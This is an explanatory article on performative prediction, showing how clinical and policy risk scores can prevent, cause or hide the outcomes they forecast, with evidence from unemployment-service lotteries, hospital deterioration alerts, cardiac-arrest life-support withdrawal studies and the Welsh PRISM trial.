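# Clinical and policy risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

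## How can a risk score change the outcome it predicts?

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome within a set time, such as dying within 30 days of an operation or still being out of work a year after losing a job. Hospitals use risk scores to choose treatments, employment offices to decide whom to help, schools to find pupils who may drop out, and police forces and courts to estimate who will offend. They all act on the score before the outcome has happened. Their response, such as a drug, a home visit or imprisonment, can prevent the predicted outcome, help to cause it, or change whether anyone records it. The score can therefore affect the outcome data later used to check its accuracy.

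A weather forecast does not work this way. If the forecast is for rain, people pack umbrellas, and the packing does nothing to the clouds. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast the weather with the price of oil, where news of a forecast rise can set off a rush of buying that carries the price past the forecast. Intensive care, they argue, is more like the oil market, since the point of a prediction there is to get somebody to do something about it. (A forecast of rain does change who gets wet. A model that predicted wet commuters would have the same trouble as the hospital's.)

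### How a score is fitted, checked and used

Modellers start with records of people whose outcomes are already known. They choose features that staff would know when making the prediction, such as age or blood pressure, and fit a formula that turns those features into a probability. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from multiple sclerosis, where the outcome is at least one relapse within two years. The records came from a Swiss cohort and held 1,752 observations on 935 patients, with 302 events. The formula, a form of logistic regression, used eight features. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Estimates were higher for younger patients, patients with more disability and patients with a recent relapse.

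A formula fitted this way estimates the *ordinary risk*, which is the chance of the outcome given a person's features, under whatever treatment was customary in the data. This is written P(Y=1 | X), where X stands for the features and Y=1 means that the outcome happened. The fitting does not separate causes from associations or remove the effects of the care that people in the records received. If doctors have treated a certain kind of patient well for years, the formula will give such patients a low risk, which holds only while that treatment continues.

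Modellers then check the score's discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The multiple sclerosis model reached 0.65, which Efthimiou and colleagues rate as low to moderate. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 people with a score of 30% go on to have the outcome. Formally, perfect calibration means P(Y=1 | score = v) = v for every value v.

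A score can have a high AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but it makes the score poorly calibrated. Giving everyone the population's average risk keeps the score calibrated but lowers the AUC to 0.5.

Somebody usually sets a threshold at which a risk score leads to action. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 10% or more on the QRISK3 calculator. At exactly 10%, one person in ten would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment, so the threshold depends on a judgement, which does not come from the formula, that helping that person outweighs the harm and cost of treating the other nine for nothing.

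A threshold can also mean less treatment for patients with a high predicted risk of death. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that doctors may keep a scarce or burdensome treatment, such as a ventilator during a pandemic, for the patients with the best predicted outcome.

### From score to response to outcome

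Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that a ward patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Suppose a doctor sees a high score and gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The score affected the blood pressure only by prompting the doctor to treat.

A score changes an outcome along this path only if it leads someone to act differently and that action makes a difference to the person concerned. Even an accurate score has no effect on the outcome if the doctor had already spotted the sepsis and ordered fluids, or if the doctor responds to the alert with a useless drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that putting a model into use is itself an intervention on patients, and that accuracy in a validation study does not establish whether the intervention does them good.

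When a risk score changes an outcome, it usually does so without changing the person's features. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of a heart disease prediction, which may alter a patient's treatment and habits, and so the chance of disease, but cannot alter the patient's age or past smoking. Sometimes the features change too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a patient who knows "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge.

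A response to a risk score can affect later data in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all three appear as a change in the figures.

- **It can change the outcome itself.** The patient with sepsis would have gone into shock, and now does not.
- **It can change whether the outcome is recorded.** Imagine a clinic that orders extra scans for everyone with a high score for a slow-growing tumour. The scans find tumours that would have gone unnoticed in people with low scores. High scorers are no sicker than they were, but the records now show more disease among them. Police patrols raise the same difficulty with crime.
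- **It can change whose outcomes anyone can see.** A lender that turns down applicants with high scores never learns which of them would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak observe that the lender's future data will then hold approved loans only. Courts that detain people face a version of this gap, which researchers call the problem of selective labels.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

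A prediction is *self-defeating* when the response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose 100 patients each have a score of 30% for a heart attack. The modellers fitted the score to records from before a certain drug existed, and it correctly predicts that 30 of the patients would have a heart attack without the drug. In response to the scores, doctors give all 100 patients the drug, which halves their risk, and 15 have a heart attack. An auditor who compares the 30 predicted heart attacks with the 15 observed may well conclude that the score is twice as high as it should be.

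The auditor's figures cannot rule that conclusion out, because the count would also have been 15 if the true risk had been 15% all along and the drug had no effect. The same ambiguity appears in real data. Efthimiou and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of in-hospital deaths among heart surgery patients, consistently overestimated mortality in data from 2001 to 2011. The overestimate alone does not show whether surgeons were acting on the scores or surgery had become safer for everyone.

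A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when the response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose another hospital gives all patients with a certain lung disease a demanding new treatment, and 50 in 100 of them die. The hospital then buys a score fitted to older records, in which almost nobody had the treatment. The score predicts an 80% risk of death for each of the next 100 patients. The doctors conclude that these cases are hopeless and withhold the treatment, and 80 patients die. The score looks perfectly calibrated, and the audit doesn't show that 30 of the deaths were avoidable.

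A self-fulfilling prediction can be welcome, as when a prediction of survival leads doctors to treat someone who then survives because of the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model and threshold whose accuracy, measured by AUC, is at least as high after deployment as before.

### Potential outcomes, confounding and trials

Both invented cases depend on a comparison with something that did not happen. Statisticians describe this comparison using *potential outcomes*, the outcomes a person would have under each possible action. Y(1) is the outcome with the action and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Every patient has both, but we can observe only one, because nobody can be treated and left untreated at the same time.

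In the heart attack example, the *untreated risk*, P(Y(0)=1 | X), is 0.30, and the risk with the drug, P(Y(1)=1 | X), is 0.15. The difference, 0.15, is the *benefit*, which is how much an action lowers risk on average among people with the same features. Statisticians also call it the conditional average treatment effect.

Ordinary risk depends on how often doctors treated the patients in the records. Suppose doctors had given the drug to half of such patients, chosen roughly at random. The ordinary risk would then be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.225. A score of 22.5% would accurately summarize the records, but it would be wrong both for a patient who takes the drug and for one who does not.

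Doctors do not choose whom to treat at random, so a treatment's benefit is hard to estimate from records. Suppose they give a drug to the 100 frailest people on a ward, of whom 60 would die without it and 40 die with it. Among 100 sturdier people who do not get the drug, 20 die. The records show 40% mortality with the drug and 20% without, so a drug that saved 20 lives appears to have doubled the death rate. This is *confounding*, in which a difference between treated and untreated people affects the outcome and can be mistaken for an effect of treatment. Analysts can adjust for frailty if someone recorded it, but it is much harder to adjust for things the doctor noticed and never recorded.

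A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who receives the treatment, so on average the groups do not differ in anything else at the start. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards, hospitals or teams by chance. This design suits tests of a score because a doctor who has seen scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster begins without the score and the clusters switch to it in random order on several dates. A trial that randomises which teams see the score measures the whole path from score to outcome, including whether anybody paid attention to the score, whereas a trial of the drug measures only the last step, from response to outcome.

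### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists worried about this problem long before anyone fitted a model to hospital records. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast.

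The best-known account of this effect is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. It opens with a parable set in 1932, in which a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. In Merton's definition, the belief is false at the start but prompts behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true", and the prophet then cites the result as proof. The essay is mainly about racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. Merton wrote that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them. In a footnote, he names the opposite case,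 a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment, the "suicidal prophecy", but does not pursue it. Later writers call such predictions self-negating, and the clinical literature often describes a model that has this effect as a "victim of its own success".

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, drops Merton's requirement that the belief be false and asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Merton had also argued that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they thought Black pupils were less able. Biggs suspects that this belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would have made no difference. The same doubt applies when a doctor cites a risk score to justify withholding treatment and the patient dies, because the score did not cause the death if the doctor would have withheld treatment anyway.

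Economists took up Morgenstern's challenge in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction. Machine learning researchers continued to assume that a model's predictions don't affect its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, which gave the subject its current name. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" is performing an act rather than describing one. The 2020 paper opens by reversing Merton's example so that the bank makes the prediction. The bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover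 itself, which makes default more likely.

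## When has a warning prevented the outcome it forecast?

The best-measured self-defeating prediction comes from Kentucky's unemployment offices in the mid-1990s. In 1993 Congress set up Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, which required states to predict which newly unemployed people were likely to use up their unemployment benefit, usually 26 weeks, and make them attend employment services early in their claim. Anyone who refused could lose the benefit. Kentucky assigned the last few places by lottery, and *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used the lottery as an experiment.

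### The Kentucky experiment

Economists at the University of Kentucky fitted the score to five years of claims, using workers' characteristics and local economic conditions. Federal rules barred them from using sex, age, race, ethnicity or veteran status. Their model predicted the share of the available benefit that each claimant would draw, which is an expected amount rather than a probability. They converted this share to a score from 1 to 20 in bands of five percentage points, so a claimant expected to draw 95 to 100% scored 20. The model predicted moderately well. A group chosen by score drew 78.3% of its possible benefit, compared with 66.6% for a group chosen at random and about 93% for one chosen with perfect foresight.

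Each week, each local office filled its places from the highest score down, until it reached a score with more claimants than places left. Suppose ten people at one office had a score of 11 that week and seven places remained. Seven of them, drawn at random, got a letter requiring them to attend, and the other three kept drawing benefits without having to attend. Between October 1994 and June 1996, Kentucky had 286 of these tied groups, with 1,236 claimants who had to attend and 745 controls who did not.

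The claimants who had to attend drew benefit for about 2.2 fewer weeks than the controls, with a standard error of half a week. They earned $1,054 more in the year after claiming, most of it in the first two quarters. They also drew $143 less in benefit, though that difference is significant only at the 10% level. The scheme cost the state about $12 per person, or $22 including start-up costs.

Much of this happened before anyone had received a service. Kentucky paid benefits every two weeks, and the letter usually arrived between the first and second cheques. About 13% of the treatment group stopped claiming after the first two weeks, compared with about 4% of the control group. The difference between the groups in the share who had stopped claiming peaked at 11 percentage points in week 12, and three-quarters of it had already appeared after week two.

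Most of those who did turn up received four to six hours of help with job search. Black and colleagues describe the requirement as a tax on leisure. The prospect of compulsory sessions made it less attractive for some claimants to delay finding work when they could do so fairly easily. The treatment group also kept leaving at a slightly higher rate for most of the following months, which could mean that the services helped those who attended, or that the letter had changed the mix of people still claiming.

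The figure of 2.2 weeks is probably somewhat too high. At an average weekly benefit of about $168, 2.2 fewer weeks should have saved roughly $370 per person, but the saving was $143, equivalent to 0.85 weeks. Black and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to the state's records. When people left benefit, found work, lost it and claimed again within the year, the records seem to have included the later payments but not all the later weeks. Among claimants listed as leaving within four weeks, the entries for payments and weeks disagreed for 116 of 290 people in the treatment group and 2 of 105 controls. The letter led more people to leave early, and some of them came back, so part of the apparent effect comes from uncounted weeks rather than less time on benefit. Black and colleagues think the overstatement is modest, partly because the extra earnings imply about two extra weeks of work.

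### Which claimants the estimate covers

Offices held a lottery only at the score where they ran out of room. Those scores ranged from 6 to 19, with a median of 16. No office held a lottery among claimants with a score of 20, so the experiment did not measure the letter's effect on the people with the longest predicted claims. It also covered only a small part of the programme. Kentucky's economy was strong, offices often had room for everybody, and 48,002 of 57,779 claimants had to attend. Only 2.6% of those who had to attend were in the tied groups.

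To see whether the result held for all treated claimants, Black and colleagues reweighted the tied groups to match them in age, education, local office and other traits, one at a time. The estimates stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 weeks. This is reassuring only if the letter's effect doesn't vary with some unrecorded trait. The lottery was still useful. An earlier evaluation of the Kentucky scheme, by Dickinson, Kreutzer and Decker, adjusted for observed differences without random assignment and found a drop of only 0.72 weeks and no effect on earnings.

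The scheme was based on the assumption that people with the longest predicted claims would gain most from the requirement. Black and colleagues checked this by splitting the tied groups into four bands.

| Score | Claimants | Change in weeks of benefit | Change in first-year earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 | 515 | −2.2 | +$940 |
| 14 or 15 | 390 | −1.9 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | 424 | −3.1 | +$4,176 |
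| 17 to 19 | 652 | −1.9 | +$690 |

The estimated effect on weeks of benefit does not rise with the score. Each of the four estimates has a standard error of about a week, so the true effect could still rise or fall slightly with the score. The earnings effects differ by more than chance would explain, but they go up and down as the score increases.

A second analysis compared the whole distribution of outcomes in the two groups, assuming that the letter did not change people's order from shortest claim to longest. The requirement had the largest effect on people whose claims would otherwise have been of medium length. It had very little effect on the people the score was meant to find, those who would have used up their benefit or come close.

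### What the successor programme has shown

Since 2015 the federal scheme has been called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment, or RESEA. Claimants selected for it must meet an adviser, who checks that they still qualify for benefit and helps them plan a job search. Many states still select claimants by their predicted risk of exhausting benefit. Several recent trials replaced the score with a random number, so they measure the requirement's effect on ordinary claimants rather than on people near a cut-off.

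Rhode Island ran its trial after an attempt to evaluate the programme without one had failed. *Rhode Island Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program Evaluation* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2025) reports that the state had used a logistic regression to pick the claimants "most likely to exhaust" their benefits. A study of those years found that claimants selected for the programme later had lower wages and less employment than those who were not. The researchers suspected confounding, because the algorithm seemed to disproportionately select highly educated claimants, who may have been able to afford a longer job search and so had less to gain from being hurried.

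The state then ran a weekly lottery from February 2022 to September 2023. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026) report the results for 23,549 claimants in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*. Selection cut time on benefit by 1.99 weeks, from an average of 17.3 weeks among the controls. It raised annual wages by $1,153 and the share of people back in work by 1.5 percentage points. About 31% of those selected never attended the meeting. Some of them met the requirement by reporting a date for going back to work. Li and colleagues conclude that the letter probably had an effect of its own, as in Kentucky.

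The effect was smaller in Washington State. Brigandi, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Evaluation*, followed 51,271 claimants who entered a lottery in 2022. Assignment to the programme shortened claims by 0.78 weeks, from an average of 14.9, and lowered the share who exhausted their benefit by 2.7 points, from 27.8%. It also raised earnings over the next two quarters by $843. Klein, Brigandi and Vance-Sherman (2025), in *An Exploration of Changes in the Effectiveness of Washington's Reemployment Services*, found that assignment through the same lottery in 2023 shortened claims by 0.59 weeks. Over a full year, assignment raised earnings by about $1,200 for the 2022 claimants but had no measurable effect on earnings for the 2023 claimants. Jobs were harder to find in 2023, and the share of claimants from the technology sector, where the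 programme seemed to do little good, had doubled.

Two other trials from 2022 and 2023 also found shorter claims and lower benefit payments. One was in Wisconsin (Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the Wisconsin Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program*). The other was in Iowa (Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of the Iowa RCM/RESEA Program*), where claimants had to keep attending meetings for as long as they drew benefits.

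The wider evidence is more mixed. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation of an earlier version of the programme in North Dakota that found no significant effect on benefits, employment or earnings. They also count 19 studies with strong causal designs in the federal government's evidence clearinghouse, of which nine found better employment and seven found higher wages. Some of the most favourable results come from Nevada, where two trials found earnings gains of 13 to 18%, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Nevada's Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program* (2023).

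Claims can also get shorter without people finding work. REA, the programme that preceded RESEA, was tested in a four-state trial covering 250,000 claimants, according to Abt Global's *Evaluating the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program (REA)*. It shortened claims by 1.3 weeks on average. Only about half of that was extra time in work, according to Abt Global's *Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Program Final Report* (2020). In the other half, people were neither working nor drawing benefit.

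Washington's figures suggest one reason is that an office can stop the payments, which prevents the predicted outcome if that outcome is somebody drawing benefit for 26 weeks. Assignment to RESEA in 2022 raised by 4.2 percentage points the chance that the state would deny or reduce a claimant's benefit, and about half of that increase came from penalties for missing the RESEA meeting.

Alabama changed its score instead of suspending it. In January 2023 the state widened the pool of claimants it could select and began contacting them earlier. Tucker (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of Targeted Workforce Interventions*, compared 16,305 participants with the same number of matched claimants and reports that claims became about half a week shorter after the change. This is weaker evidence than a lottery because the matching used only age, education, gender and veteran status, so the two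 groups could differ in many other ways. Earlier contact alone could also have shortened the claims, even if selection did not improve.

### Hospital alerts and opioid reviews

In medicine the predicted outcome is often death, and most of the evidence that a warning prevented it comes from studies without random assignment. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British district hospital before and after it installed a system that monitored patients' vital signs and, when these became abnormal, notified a rapid response team. The study included 2,139 patients before the change and 2,263 after. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 (about 8.1% of patients) to 147 (about 6.5%).

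Every step between the alert and the outcome is visible here, so it is plausible that the alerts changed the outcome. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the season, the staff or the kind of patient on the wards. The number of patients with "do not attempt resuscitation" orders rose from 99 to 135 over the same interval, so the two groups may have differed.

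Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, allowed a better comparison because its northern California hospitals introduced their warning system at different times. The system used a model to estimate the chance that a ward patient would deteriorate within the next 12 hours. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and phoned the hospital's rapid response nurse when a patient seemed to need attention. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was running with patients who crossed it at hospitals where nobody yet saw the alerts. After adjustment, fewer patients in the first group died within 30 days. Using the same threshold for both groups removes much of the confounding, but not all of it, because patients were not randomly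 assigned to the periods before and after the launch, and care may have been improving anyway.

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego used it to send alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) compared the months after its introduction with the period before. More patients with sepsis received the full set of recommended early treatments, and fewer died in hospital than expected from the earlier trend. The rise in treatment supports the view that the alerts reduced deaths, since they would have to do so by changing treatment. However, the study had no comparison group of similar departments without the alerts over the same months, so it has the same basic weakness as the British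 study.

The clinical study with the strongest design comes from the Veterans Affairs health system. Its STORM tool estimates the risk of an overdose or suicide-related event among patients prescribed opioids, and the health system required teams of clinicians to review the cases of the highest-risk patients. *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne et al., 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial that randomized when each medical centre had to extend the reviews further down the risk ranking. Patients added by the extension had lower all-cause mortality.

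As in Kentucky, the estimate covers people near a cut-off. The trial has no comparison group for patients at the top of the ranking, because they were subject to review everywhere. Deaths from all causes are also a broader outcome than STORM predicts, and a careful review of a patient's whole case could save lives in ways that have little to do with opioids.

### The score's share of the effect

The effects reported so far do not show how much the score contributed. Measuring that requires comparing outcomes when the service goes to people chosen by score with outcomes when the same amount of service goes to people chosen another way.

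For unemployment benefit, that share looks small. Rhode Island chose claimants at random and shortened their claims by almost as much as Kentucky did with a score, though the comparison is loose because the trials were a quarter of a century apart and in different states. Washington allows a closer comparison because Brigandi and colleagues recorded the score each claimant would have had under the old system. The programme shortened benefit by 0.62 weeks for claimants above the median score and by 0.92 weeks for those at or below it. If the state had places for half its claimants, filling them with the higher-scoring half would save 0.62 weeks per place, while filling them by lottery would save about 0.77, the average of the two groups.

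On those figures, using the score makes the programme slightly worse. The gap between the two halves is 0.30 weeks with a standard error of 0.21, so it could easily be chance, but nothing suggests a gain from using the score. The earnings results are clearer. In the first quarter after the claim, the programme added about $650 to the earnings of claimants with low scores and $174 for those with high scores. These figures exclude claimants with the top 5% of scores, whom Washington kept out of the lottery. Klein and colleagues recommend that the state select people by how much they are likely to benefit, a proposal discussed in a later section.

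The service has two parts, the obligation to attend and the help itself. The early departures in Kentucky must be due to the obligation, since those people had received no help yet. In Wisconsin, requiring a second session shortened claims further than requiring only the first. The second session might have been useful, but it was also another appointment to avoid. Montana tested the help more directly. The Minneapolis Fed's *Final Report for the Enhanced Services Pilot of the Montana Reemployment Services* explains that the state first selected claimants by score, up to 100 a week for most of the study, and then randomly assigned them to the ordinary service or an enhanced one. Everyone in that comparison had been selected the same way and had to attend, so a difference in outcomes would come from the extra services.

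A hospital alert differs because the score also determines when staff check on a patient. Most ward patients are not about to deteriorate, so a rapid response team sent to patients at random would waste nearly all of its visits. The score therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the benefit than it does in an unemployment office, though that share depends on what staff would have noticed without it. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* that job counsellors in Flanders knew things about people's prospects that the official risk score missed, and an experienced ward nurse may have the same advantage.

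The Kaiser comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the remote nurses, because the hospitals gained both together. A trial could separate them by giving every hospital the remote nurses and randomly assigning whether the nurses work from the model's alerts or from a simple rule based on vital signs. In the PRISM trial, family doctors in Wales received roughly the opposite arrangement, a score with little new service attached, and the results were much less encouraging.

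## When has a medical prediction helped to bring about its own outcome?

The best-documented cases come from intensive care, where doctors may respond to a bad prognosis by stopping the treatment that keeps the patient alive. For example, a man's heart stops in the street, and his brain goes without oxygen for some minutes before paramedics revive him. Three days later he is still in a coma on a ventilator. Doctors test his reflexes, scan his brain and record its electrical activity, and conclude that he will never wake, or will wake severely disabled. His family agrees to withdraw the ventilator, and he dies.

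In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) discuss a very similar case. They think the decision can be highly reasonable, but they worry that nobody will ever find out if the prognosis was wrong.

According to *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), doctors who expect a death and then see one grow more confident in the signs they relied on. The death also goes into the records. Researchers who later study those records find that patients with those signs nearly always died, which seems to confirm that the signs predict death.

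Doctors and researchers need to know what would happen to patients if treatment continued, but nobody can observe this for patients taken off life support. In the Pittsburgh registry that Elmer and colleagues used, 620 of 2,391 comatose patients (26%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or died from organ failure or a second arrest, when doctors may also have withheld some treatment. If all of them could have recovered, the figure would have been 86%. Nobody can narrow the range between 26% and 86% from the death records alone.

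### Brain haemorrhage

In an early warning about bleeding inside the brain, *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker and colleagues (2001) argued that doctors who believed treatment was futile could withdraw it and so bring about the poor outcome they expected. The level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome in their data, and they warned that withdrawals would bias any statistical model fitted to such patients. Some patients in categories thought to have poor outcomes did reasonably well with aggressive treatment. The link between support and survival is consistent with a self-fulfilling prognosis, but it could also be due to confounding if doctors withdrew support mainly from the sickest patients.

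The predictions in those cases were doctors' judgements, but a computed score can have the same fault if many of the patients whose records were used to build it died after treatment was withdrawn. The ICH Score, a points scale published in 2001, converts the severity of a brain haemorrhage into a predicted chance of dying within 30 days. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) tested the score on 109 patients who had no new do-not-resuscitate order during their first five days. Based on their scores, half would be expected to die within 30 days, but 20.2% did.

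Part of the 30-percentage-point gap may come from how patients were selected. According to a summary by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, 148 of the 417 patients ill enough to be considered had a do-not-resuscitate order before day five, and only 109 entered the study. Families and doctors probably choose such orders more readily for patients who look worst in ways the score does not measure, so the 109 may have had better prospects than their scores indicated. Care may also have improved in the meantime, as with EuroSCORE, and the overestimate does not show that anyone acted on the score.

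Staff at a British hospital introduced a package of early treatment for brain haemorrhage, and survival improved markedly. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, attribute the improvement to a fall in do-not-resuscitate orders written within 24 hours of arrival. That fits the idea that a prediction of death can be self-fulfilling, though doctors would also have less reason to write such orders for patients who respond well to early treatment.

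### Early withdrawal after cardiac arrest

Guidelines tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before judging whether a comatose patient will recover, because no earlier sign reliably rules out recovery. Many doctors do not wait. In a North American trial of resuscitation methods from 2007 to 2009, 4,265 patients survived at least an hour after reaching hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 919 of them within about three days because they expected severe brain damage, and all 919 died.

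Researchers later matched 916 of these patients to others of similar age, medical history and heart rhythm whose doctors had not withdrawn support so early. Of the patients they were matched to, 25% left hospital alive and 16% did so in good functional condition. At that rate, early withdrawal would account for about 2,300 avoidable deaths a year across the United States. *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (May, Ruthazer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from 24 hospitals, where doctors withdrew support early from 459 of 2,688 patients and 21% of the patients matched to them had a good outcome.

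Confounding probably makes these estimates too high. The North American trial had no detailed information about how deeply unconscious each patient was or what the brain tests showed, both of which a doctor would look at before withdrawing support.

### Places where doctors rarely withdraw life support

South Korea and parts of Italy offer a better test, because doctors there seldom withdraw life support even when the prognosis is poor. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 497 withdrawals made after the recommended 72 hours in two international trials, and looked for similar patients in a Korean registry and an Italian study. Under European guidelines, doctors should generally find at least two listed signs, such as absent pupil reflexes or a highly abnormal recording of brain activity, before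 predicting a poor outcome.

The pessimism was justified for patients with two or more signs. None of the 133 matched Korean patients or the 69 matched Italian patients could live independently six months later. Some were alive (15% in Korea and 25% in Italy), but all of them had severe disability. Including unmatched patients, 413 people in the Korean and Italian groups had two or more signs, and none had a good outcome, so the true rate of good recovery in such patients is probably below 1%.

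The results were very different once the comparison included patients with fewer signs. Across all matched pairs, 1 of 298 patients had a good outcome after a withdrawal, compared with 55 (18%) of their Korean matches. In the Italian comparison, none of the 166 patients had a good outcome after a withdrawal, compared with 43 (26%) of their matches. The paper's abstract gives 18 to 26% as the rate for patients with fewer than two signs, but those figures cover every matched patient. Nobody with two or more signs recovered, so all the recoveries were among matches with fewer signs or too few tests to tell. Their recovery rate works out at about 37% in Korea and 46% in Italy.

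If the matching was fair, doctors withdrew life support from many people who had a substantial chance of recovery, but it may not have been entirely fair. Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients on age, circumstances of the arrest and number of bad signs, among other things, but their list does not include whether the Korean or Italian patient was still in a coma when the other patient's doctors withdrew support, typically about six days after the arrest. Most patients who recover well wake within three or four days. Some of the matches may therefore have been awake by day six, and comparing them with people who were still unconscious would exaggerate how many of those people would have recovered with continued support.

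A broader comparison in the same paper is less alarming. Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the full trials and registries, including those whose doctors never withdrew support, and 31 to 32% had a good outcome in both groups. Their weighted estimate is that late withdrawals prevented about 88 good recoveries. That would lower the rate of good outcomes among the 2,768 patients in the two trials by about three percentage points, which differences in patients and treatment between countries could easily hide. The broader comparison doesn't rule out such a loss, but it makes a much larger one unlikely.

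Korea and Italy are also an imperfect test because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who expect a patient to die may hold back other treatments even if they keep the ventilator running.

The German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose life-sustaining therapy was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. A single bad sign could mislead. In the first week, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later had a good outcome. One patient with two bad signs that week also recovered, and those signs had gone by the second week. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs at their latest tests within 14 days had a good outcome.

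Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a true recovery rate as high as 20%, but the result agrees with the Korean and Italian figures. Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew support within four weeks. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued treatment, which is some evidence that these withdrawals did not prevent many recoveries.

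Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review the 1,431 uncertain deaths in Pittsburgh, with three or four specialists on each case, and to estimate the chance that the patient would have left hospital conscious if treatment had continued. Every reviewer put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the other 48%, the reviewers disagreed. All the reviewers put the chance at 10% or above in only 18 cases. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, and they had formed their judgement in a field where such patients usually die, so their estimates may carry the same bias that the study set out to measure.

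In all the cardiac arrest studies, doctors made the prediction themselves from tests and guideline criteria. None of the studies tested what happens when a computer gives doctors a probability.

### The PRISM trial in Wales

The Predictive Risk Stratification Model (PRISM) gives doctors an estimate of each patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, based on 37 variables that include past care and local deprivation. The hope was that family doctors would use it to find the people at highest risk and keep them out of hospital. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a stepped-wedge trial in which 32 general practices in south Wales, with 230,099 patients, gained access to PRISM in random order over about a year.

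Emergency admissions rose by about 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5%, and costs by £76 per person per year. The software and its support cost only 11p per person in the first year. The death rate did not change.

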